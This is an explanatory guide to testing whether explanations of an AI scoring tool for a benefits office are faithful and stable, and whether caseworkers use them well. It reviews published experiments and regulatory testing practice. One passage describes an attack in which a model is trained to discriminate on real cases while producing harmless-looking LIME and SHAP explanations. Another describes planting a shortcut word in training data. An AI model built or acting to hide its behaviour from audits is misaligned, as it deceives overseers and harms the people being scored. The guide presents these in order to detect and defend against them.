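Suppose the tool scores an application at 0.69 and lists ten features. The assessor replaces the values of the top three with those from an ordinary application that the office paid.

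| Features replaced | Score, in the explanation's order | Average score, in random orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The gaps are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.16, an average of 0.18, so the ranking contains information about the model. If both columns had fallen at the same rate, a list in random order would have been just as good. The assessor can also run the test in reverse, starting from the ordinary application and putting the applicant's own values back.

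*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good model of the procedure. It tested attributions for 30 sales series against random orders and repeated everything with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices software makes). The average gap in the removal test stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 across the seeds. But the gap varied between series with a standard deviation of about 0.24, as large as the average. For some series, the ranking may therefore have been no better than chance. An auditor should report the share of files that fail as well as the average, because each applicant gets only one explanation.

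The usual weakness of this test is a poorly chosen replacement value. For the applicant whose letter gives a rent of 640 euros and whose form gives 460, the mismatch is 180 euros. If the assessor "removes" the rent on the form by setting it to 0, the mismatch grows to 640 euros and the score may rise. That would look like evidence that the explanation was wrong about rent. Setting both rents to the same figure tests the stated reason properly.

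Two ways of testing an explanation can give contradictory results even when the model is a simple formula. Suppose the score is A + 3B and a case has A = 4 and B = 1. Setting a feature to zero lowers the score by 4 for A and by 3 for B, so a list that puts A first passes. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature instead raises the score by up to 1 for A and up to 3 for B, so a list that puts B first does better.

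Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens for linear models in general. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. The reverse test gave steadier rankings, but most of its score came from images unlike anything the model had seen in training. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. A provider can therefore choose a replacement that makes its method score well, so the auditor should ask for results with at least two replacements.

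Retraining the model after each removal avoids the unrealistic inputs, since the new model has learned from files that lack the same information. Sarpong and Commey call this one of the more defensible tests, though an expensive one. Another drawback for an audit is that it tests a series of new models rather than the one the office uses.

Unrealistic test inputs can also help a dishonest provider hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real cases while LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations. Both methods query the model with artificial mixtures of features, and the model does not discriminate on those. The auditor can guard against this by editing real files in realistic ways, such as removing a letterhead.

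If a tester plants a shortcut in the training data, the correct explanation is known in advance. In a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey recommend for text, the tester adds a particular word to some of the training texts, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. The benefits provider could train a test copy of its model on letters, with every letter that contains the word "harbour" labelled "refer". If the method ranks "harbour" near the top for only 60 of 100 such letters, it would probably also miss a shortcut such as a letterhead.

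### Repeating the run with another random seed

The assessor can compare the top reasons from five or more runs on the same file, each with a different seed, by counting how many they share. Suppose one run names rent, payslip and address, and the next names rent, account number and household size. The two lists contain five different features and share one, so their Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the shared fraction, is 0.8. Identical lists have a distance of 0.

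Stability varies a great deal between datasets. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case on one type of neural network. With German credit data and diabetes data, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. With a larger set of loan records, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Confident predictions did not guarantee stable lists of features, and on the loan records their lists were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain predictions. A stability result from someone else's data therefore shows very little about a provider's own tool.

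This test usually goes wrong when the assessor compares the values but not their order. If rent has a value of 0.101 and address 0.099, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order.

The provider's training process has a seed too, and changing it produces a new model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly related, no overall ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap places as the top factor in about half of the retrained models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

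Their check is easy to run. The provider trains at least five models and compares the importance of two features in each. Suppose the importance of rent minus that of housing allowance is 0.04, −0.03, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 in five models. The average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.035. Dividing the average by 0.035/√5 gives 0.63, well below the cut-off of 1.96, so the provider should report a tie instead of naming rent as more important.

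Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%. This would give the benefits office more stable explanations, but each would describe an average over many models, only one of which scored the applicant. Caraker and colleagues also argue that providers should disclose the instability in their documentation under Article 13. Disclosure seems sensible for any tool whose provider retrains it regularly.

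### Comparing near-identical cases

The assessor makes a small change that shouldn't matter, confirms that the score hardly moves, and compares the explanations. For example, adding one euro to the rent in both the letter and the form leaves the mismatch at 180 euros. Suppose the score stays at 0.69, but the value for rent falls from +0.31 to +0.12 and the value for address rises from +0.08 to +0.27, so the main reason changes from rent to address. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that any edit within a set limit can produce. Max-sensitivity is 0.19 here if no other edit within the limit changes the explanation more and the assessor measures change by the feature that moved most.

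Such results are common. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed tests of this kind and found that widely used methods did poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists small input changes, repeated runs and the sampling process among the reasons LIME's explanations vary.

The assessor still has to find out whether the method or the model is at fault. Running both files with the same seed helps to rule out sampling noise. If the explanations still differ, the model's score may change abruptly with small changes in this applicant's data, as in the heart-disease random forest that Günther and colleagues examined. In that case the unstable explanation is accurate, and a smoother one would hide this behaviour. The office should then worry about the model, because a caseworker can't give an applicant reliable advice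 about a score that depends on a one-euro difference.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test explanations of image classifiers. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the pixels each explanation highlighted before and after.

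Plain gradients changed when the model was scrambled, as they should. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture for a scrambled model as for a trained one. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using the model. People had found these pictures convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

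Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on randomly shuffled labels, with similar results. Looking at the pictures was a poor way to judge the results of either test. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's shape remained visible after they randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

For the benefits tool, the provider can compare how the explanation ranks features for the trained model and for the scrambled one. Suppose five features rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the trained model and 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 for the scrambled one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is −0.10, so the explanation depends on the model. If the order had stayed the same, the ranking would probably reflect something about the letter, such as which words are rare. The auditor has to ask the provider to run this test because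 it requires access to the weights.

Later work made the verdicts less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text and again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A pass or fail on someone else's images therefore doesn't establish whether a method would pass on letters about rent. Sarpong and Commey's overview of published results lists no result of this test for LIME or two common versions of SHAP.

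They also describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. A comparison of three methods, some real and some imaginary, shows why an assessor needs several tests.

| Explanation | Removal | New seed | Near-identical cases | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three reasons for everyone | Fails on most files | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Three reasons drawn at random | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
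| Exact SHAP values for the payslip file | Passes | Passes | Passes if the edit leaves both warning signs alone | Passes |

The SHAP list passes because it ranks the account mismatch above the payslip, and correcting the mismatch does lower the score more. The list describes the model accurately, but a caseworker can still misread it.

### Scoring methods from a desk

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer a way to compare methods without running anything. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and divided each rating by 5. They also read the Act to decide how much each property matters under each article, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partial requirements. The properties fall into three groups, and the score for a group is:

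Σ (legal weight × rating) / Σ legal weights

The compliance score is the unweighted average of the scores for the groups that the article requires. A method gets a score only if it suits the article's purpose, so a method that explains single cases can't count towards documentation of the whole model.

For Articles 13 and 14, two groups count.

| Property | Legal weight | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
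| Names only features that matter | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Omits no feature that matters | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Faithfulness** | | **0.88** | **0.40** |
| Stays similar for similar cases | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Robustness** | | **0.80** | **0.20** |
| **Compliance score** | | **0.84** | **0.30** |

SHAP's faithfulness is (0.75 + 1 + 0.45) / 2.5 = 0.88, and averaging that with 0.80 gives a final score of 0.84. This is the highest of the ten methods. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build readable rules, is second with 0.70. Sovrano and colleagues print only the top three scores, but their formula gives LIME 0.30. That is close to the minimum of 0.20 for a rated method, since the lowest rating is 1 out of 5.

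The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are opinions. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues checked them against the literature and changed every one. The rankings held up when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

SHAP's rating of 4 out of 5 for stability is the hardest to accept. It is defensible relative to LIME, since *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable, while warning that no method can be the most stable on every dataset and model. But a method can be more stable than LIME and still be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both methods on a neural network, and both averaged below 0.50, its threshold for high instability. The results from Hwang and colleagues' loan records and Günther and colleagues'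 random forest also suggest instability. The rating suits exact SHAP values on a smooth model, and the office may have neither.

Lowering that rating to 2 would reduce SHAP's score to 0.74, which would still rank first. If the assessor also gave SHAP a 2 for resisting manipulation, because of the attack by Slack and colleagues, its score would fall to 0.64, behind RuleSHAP and PDP (0.65), a method that plots a feature's average effect. So the ranking depends on two ratings on which specialists could reasonably disagree.

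The formula also gives simplicity no weight for Articles 13 and 14. A SHAP list with 60 features gets the same 0.84 as one with three, although Article 13 requires instructions that are concise and comprehensible to deployers. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left out how a provider presents an explanation because they consider that too dependent on context. This is a reasonable limit for their study, but it means a high score is not evidence that a deployer understands the explanation. For explanations to affected people under Article 86, having few features does count, as one of three equally weighted groups in the score.

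Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the scores don't prove compliance, are meaningful only relative to the other methods they rated, and assume a careful implementation. They leave trials in real deployments to future work. They also suggest showing users simpler rules and keeping SHAP in the technical file. The scores can help an engineer draw up a shortlist, but an auditor can't use them to pass a tool, because the payslip tool and its additive competitor would both get 0.84 even though they behave differently.

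### Comparing the score with a list of checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 48 smaller requirements and matches them with 66 verification activities, each marked as a control (a procedure or document) or a test. It gives no overall score, so a strong result in one area can't hide a gap in another.

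The list covers more of the office's situation than the compliance score does, including manual override, logs and calibration, but its coverage of explanations is thin. Its activities include checking whether the system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique, whether visual tools highlight relevant regions, and whether the provider discloses limitations and explains technical terms in plain language. None of them involves checking whether an explanation is faithful or stable, or whether anyone understood it.

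Buscemi and colleagues applied the list to software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles, in a project with the manufacturer Scania. The explainability entry records that engineers use SHAP to validate which features contribute to a detection, but nothing in the list checks the SHAP explanations themselves. The users were also engineers, who can investigate an odd result. One entry, keeping the SHAP explanations shown for review in the operational logs, would suit the benefits office well.

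Buscemi and colleagues intend others to extend the list, so an assessor can keep its structure and attach a harder test to each activity:

| Activity in the list | How the benefits tool could pass | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanations | It produces a SHAP list | Remove the named features, and repeat the run with five seeds |
| Highlighted regions | The heatmap shades "rent" | Randomise the weights and see whether the shading changes |
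| Model calibration | The provider supplies a calibration table | Compare the scores with the office's own recent outcomes |
| Disclaimers | The manual mentions limitations | Check that the limits appear beside the explanation on the screen |
| Plain language | A glossary defines "attribution" | Ask caseworkers what the explanation means |

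## What experiments found when people decided with these explanations

An explanation that describes the model accurately may still leave a caseworker's decisions unchanged, or make them worse. To measure this, researchers give people the same cases and the same AI advice, show an explanation to only some of them, and compare both groups' decisions with known answers.

Assessors also need to know how well people decide alone and how well the AI does alone. If people using the AI do better than both, researchers call this complementary performance. If they do worse than the AI alone, their involvement has lowered accuracy, even if the explanation helped them.

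### People with an AI seldom beat the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In each, people made better decisions with advice and explanations from the AI than they did alone, but worse than the AI did alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
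| Spotting invented hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The people who judged hotel reviews gained more than 23 points, but they could have gained 36 by copying the AI every time. People can therefore benefit from explained advice without understanding the explanation, by more often following an AI that decides better than they do.

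A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

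The AI Act will require human oversight of the benefits office's tool, so the office can't leave out the caseworker. It needs to know whether an explanation helps the caseworker catch the tool's mistakes.

### Explanations persuade people of wrong advice too

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people and the AI were about equally accurate and could correct each other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version. The review tasks paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

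On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, and for reviews, explanations chosen by a person worked no better than those from software.

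These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, only people's acceptance of correct advice changed measurably.

The effect of an explanation depends heavily on the tool giving the advice. Suppose caseworkers choose between two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. Suppose also that an explanation raises the share of right advice they follow from 80% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 60%.

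| Tool's advice is right in | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 files | 78 | 80.5 |
| 80 of 100 files | 76 | 76 |
| 60 of 100 files | 72 | 67 |

The same explanation helps when the tool is most accurate and does harm when it is least accurate. In the middle row nothing seems to change, but caseworkers follow 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations with the explanation, compared with 8 without it. A successful trial with an accurate tool is therefore weak evidence of how the explanation will affect decisions if the tool becomes less accurate.

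Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the decisions of 283 participants. Each participant saw data on 15 university students, such as grades and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and could change their answer. Some got no explanation, while others saw which facts had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or a written text.

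Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. With written explanations, people new to AI switched at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

| Who saw the explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
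|---|---|---|
| New to AI, written text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced with AI, written text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Experience with AI did not reliably protect people from following wrong advice. Experienced people who saw bar charts followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. These subgroup figures are descriptive and come from an unplanned analysis.

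Comparisons between the formats are also uncertain. People who saw highlighting or no explanation got predictions that the researchers had fixed in advance, while people who saw charts or texts got predictions from a deliberately weakened model, so the wrong advice may have concerned different students. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of right and wrong advice among people who all read texts, and the result of that comparison is more worrying for an office whose staff have never used such a tool.

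### Seeing the whole model can hide its mistakes

A provider could try to avoid this problem by showing the model itself instead of an argument for its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model that added an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the result. The model had a two-feature version and an eight-feature version, which made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

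People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the model.

The formula also made it harder to notice a serious mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole US and got the same result.

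The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Participants who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

A caseworker busy adding up contributions from each field could similarly overlook a rent of 46 euros that should be 460. Readable models can still be useful, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the bathroom problem by reading the formula. An auditor looking for weaknesses has time to do that, but a caseworker with a pile of files may not.

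### What happened with professionals

Crowd workers usually have no expertise in the task and little at stake, so experiments with professionals are more relevant to the benefits office. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

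Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model's predictions and image-based explanations together than with no AI. In the more important test, the researchers made the models systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Clinical knowledge was therefore not enough for clinicians to use the explanations as a warning of bias.

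This could be a failure of these particular explanations. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools that show clinicians why a model makes a specific decision. But image explanations like the ones tested are common in medicine, and a provider that offers them as a safeguard against bias would need evidence that its own version protects against it.

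Another experiment had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The 0.8-point gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice could also explain it because the heatmap came last. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, so favourable claims in this field often come from weakly designed studies.

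**Nurse scheduling** is closer to office work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, used software that suggests changes to a shift plan. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

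Participants mostly spoke well of the explanations, but they accepted nearly the same number of suggestions with them (4.50 on average) as without them (4.44). Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same, at 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without on a seven-point scale. However, eye tracking showed that with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

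Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons reassured planners and replaced some of their own checking. That is plausible, although a screen with more text also takes longer to read. The study didn't record whether each suggestion was good, so planners might have accepted better or worse suggestions while accepting the same number overall. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

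The same staff struggled with forecasts that showed uncertainty as a shaded band around a line. When the researchers asked which days were most uncertain, many picked the day with the highest peak instead of the one with the widest band, even with an explanatory note available. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 when the band appeared, but their answers to the other questions did not significantly change. One planner asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

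A study of **sleep diagnosis** produced the most favourable result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) trained eight professionals to use software that finds arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or as a review after marking a recording by hand, and worked each way once with explanations and once without. The explanations included the AI's confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had most influenced each suggestion.

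When people saw the AI's suggestions at the review stage, their F1 score averaged 90% of the AI's own score with explanations and 69% without. Kraft and colleagues report this as an improvement of about 30%. Explanations made no significant difference when people saw the suggestions from the start.

The improvement is less certain than it sounds, because the sessions with and without explanations used different patients' recordings. The AI scored 0.66 on the recording used with explanations and 0.75 on the other, and its lower score makes people look better relative to it in the session with explanations. People's own score rose from 0.52 to 0.59, or about 13%, and some of that rise may also be due to the different recordings.

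The result also depends on whose annotations count as correct. The scores above use the annotations of the clinic whose data had trained the AI. On that measure, reviewing their work with the AI raised people's average score from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also scored people against a consensus that combined the clinic's annotations with the participants' own unaided ones. Against the consensus, the average was 0.57 both before and after the review, because people had added false arousals along with real ones.

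Participants tended to add more of the AI's suggestions when they saw explanations, so the explanations may have taught them to mark recordings the way the clinic does. That is useful if the clinic's practice is right. A town that trained its tool on past referrals and measured success by agreement with them would also have difficulty telling whether decisions had improved or just moved closer to past practice.

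### Why the results differ

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help someone reject wrong advice only if it makes the error visible. This explains much of the evidence. A highlighted word in a beer review shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. By contrast, a caseworker who is told "The letter gives a rent of 640 euros and the form gives 460" can check this against the file in seconds.

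People also have little reason to use an explanation that takes as long to work through as the original problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer without help.

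Spillner and colleagues also found signs that people were saving effort. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI's advice in that case also agreed with what they already thought, and people generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. Decisions made in a few seconds were about as accurate as slower ones, so these people weren't simply careless.

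This leaves a gap in human oversight. A caseworker who has already decided to refer a file has little reason to study an explanation of why the tool also recommends referral, even if both are wrong.

**Domain knowledge** can help people notice when a reason makes no sense, but its effect is inconsistent. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. An expert may already know what the explanation says, while a beginner can learn from it but is also easier to mislead, so results from one group may not apply to another. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user studies, of which 33 tested only non-experts and just one included people who reported a visual impairment.

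It also matters whether the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a caseworker and a tool each get 20 of 100 files wrong. The pair could in principle get all 100 right if their mistakes are on different files, but if they get the same 20 wrong, no explanation will let one correct the other.

In Bansal and colleagues' book review task, most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. On those reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. In the other two tasks, explanations lowered accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. The researchers suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less. But the AI was rarely right on the book reviews that people found hard, so its help added little overall.

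Several of these experiments used models that were weak by current standards. The one that answered the law school questions was right only 65% of the time, far below what a leading language model can do now. More accurate models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to notice. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to explanations than of how accurate an office would be with a new tool.

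### Designs that reduced overreliance, and what they cost

**Asking for the person's own judgement first** has been studied the longest. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice at once. Of the other two, one made people wait for the advice and the other made them click to request it. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less.

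One of the apartment experiments fits this finding. When people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who could see its formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making an estimate forces people to look at the case. They also changed other parts of the procedure, so estimating first may not be the only cause.

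The method doesn't remove overreliance. In Spillner and colleagues' analysis, all participants had given their own answer first, yet those new to AI still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 73.3% of cases when they read a text. The method can also make people stubborn. The longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it, and across all formats they rejected right advice about half the time. The benefits office would also have to make a full judgement on every file, which would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

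**Warnings about unusual cases** worked well in the apartment experiment, but the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and why. A real tool would have to detect such cases itself. If it warned about every third file, caseworkers would probably start ignoring the warnings. The method suits problems that software can find with a fixed rule, such as two different rents or a wage of zero.

**Giving reasons for the other answer** is another way to create doubt. Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive display that explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and also gave reasons for the alternative when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

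In each set of 50 reviews, the AI misjudged eight, and seven of these were among the 25 doubtful cases, so the display raised doubt about most of the AI's mistakes. But the AI was right about the other 18 doubtful reviews, so anyone who rejected its answer on every doubtful review would have been wrong more often than right. The caseworker needs a way to resolve the doubt, such as phoning the applicant.

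**Using the AI to review finished work** keeps the person's first judgement independent. In the sleep study, people's total counts were closer to the clinic's when the AI's suggestions came as a review. When the suggestions came from the start, people undercounted by an average of 24 percentage points more. But six of the eight professionals preferred having the AI's help from the start, and the review sessions took about twice as long. Adding explanations raised the median review time from 38 minutes to 66.

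**Making the check easier** avoids some of these problems. The software can put the two rents side by side, link each to the page it came from, and show what the score would be if they matched. The maze experiments support this approach, but in a maze, seeing that a route reaches the exit is enough to confirm the answer. A caseworker who sees two different rents still has to find out which is correct and whether the difference affects the benefit.

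A quick check can also draw attention away from what it doesn't cover. A caseworker who has confirmed the rents in ten seconds may feel that the file needs no further thought, even if the model's output actually depended on the debt-advice charity's letterhead.

### Why satisfaction ratings and proxy tasks mislead

Providers often test explanations by asking users whether they find them helpful. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 70% of people who saw the adaptive display with explanations chosen by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate. The nurse planners' positive comments were also a poor guide to what they accepted.

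In the sleep study, professionals rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without. One thought the explanations made the work much faster but took about twice as long with them at the review stage. Another said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the two recordings used to check this, only about 35% of the AI's marks were correct by the consensus standard, and that professional had the lowest score of the eight. Kraft and colleagues treat this as a sign of misplaced trust.

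High ratings still have some value, because people may not use a display they dislike. But designs that interrupt users can score badly because they make people work harder, so an office that chose displays by satisfaction survey would tend to reject these designs.

A proxy task replaces the real decision with something easier to measure, usually whether people can predict the AI's output from its explanation. The two-feature apartment formula would easily have passed such a test, but people who were shown it were no better at deciding when to follow the model, and worse at correcting its largest mistake.

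In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues compared proxy tasks with actual decisions. According to Spillner and colleagues, people's results on the proxy tasks did not predict how well they made the actual decisions, and neither did their opinions of the explanations. A caseworker can learn to predict that the tool will output "refer" for an applicant whom the office should pay.

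## Testing an explanation with the people who will use it

To find out whether caseworkers can use an explanation, an assessor can work through a checklist or run an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these as two ends of a scale. Its sample checklist covers whether overseers know about their tendency to trust outputs too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice and override wrong outputs.

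A checklist takes little effort, but oversight that doesn't work can pass it, since an attendance list is enough to prove "adequate training". Buscemi and colleagues include an item in their list on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, but they class it as a control, not a test.

An experiment measures oversight directly, but it needs specialist staff and its results may not hold in another office. Langer and colleagues also leave open how often to repeat the experiment, for example after an update or a change of staff. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because someone can always justify it afterwards. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias doesn't yet provide such standards.

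Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as the attendance list does. It is safer to base the amount of testing on the possible harm.

### Letting the risk decide

The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, already asks some device manufacturers for results from tests with users. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) explains that whether a manufacturer should submit them depends mainly on whether the device involves critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA also considers how complex the device is and what is known about errors with similar ones. For example, a new touch screen for programming an implanted pump needs test results,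 but a new blood lancet doesn't, because it is simple and people have used similar ones for years.

A similar scale for explanations could have three levels, each of which includes the checks above it in the table.

| Level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document review and technical checks | A mistake is easy to reverse and affects nobody's rights | A tool that sorts incoming post by department |
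| Comprehension test | Staff have to interpret the output, but someone else reviews the decision before it takes effect | A tool that drafts a priority list for a team leader |
| Decision test | A wrong decision can seriously harm someone, and the user is the last person to check it | The benefits tool |

The benefits tool belongs at the highest level, because a needless check can delay someone's rent money by six weeks. The comprehension test comes first, since running an experiment with a screen that caseworkers misread makes little sense.

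### How regulators test leaflets and devices

EU law requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine's packaging. The European Commission's 2009 guideline, reproduced in *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), describes one way to do this. The Croatian medicines agency, HALMED, still refers companies to the guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

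An interviewer first tries out the questions on three to six people. Ten more people then answer 12 to 15 questions in at most 45 minutes, using the leaflet exactly as patients will receive it. Participants have to find the information, put it in their own words and say what they would do. The questions use different words from the leaflet, so nobody can answer by matching phrases. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough, then confirms the result with ten others.

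To pass, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must understand it. That is 81% overall, or 16 of 20 people under the guideline. Each question must reach that mark separately. The UK's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* likewise forbids combining results across questions and expects companies to set the criteria before the test.

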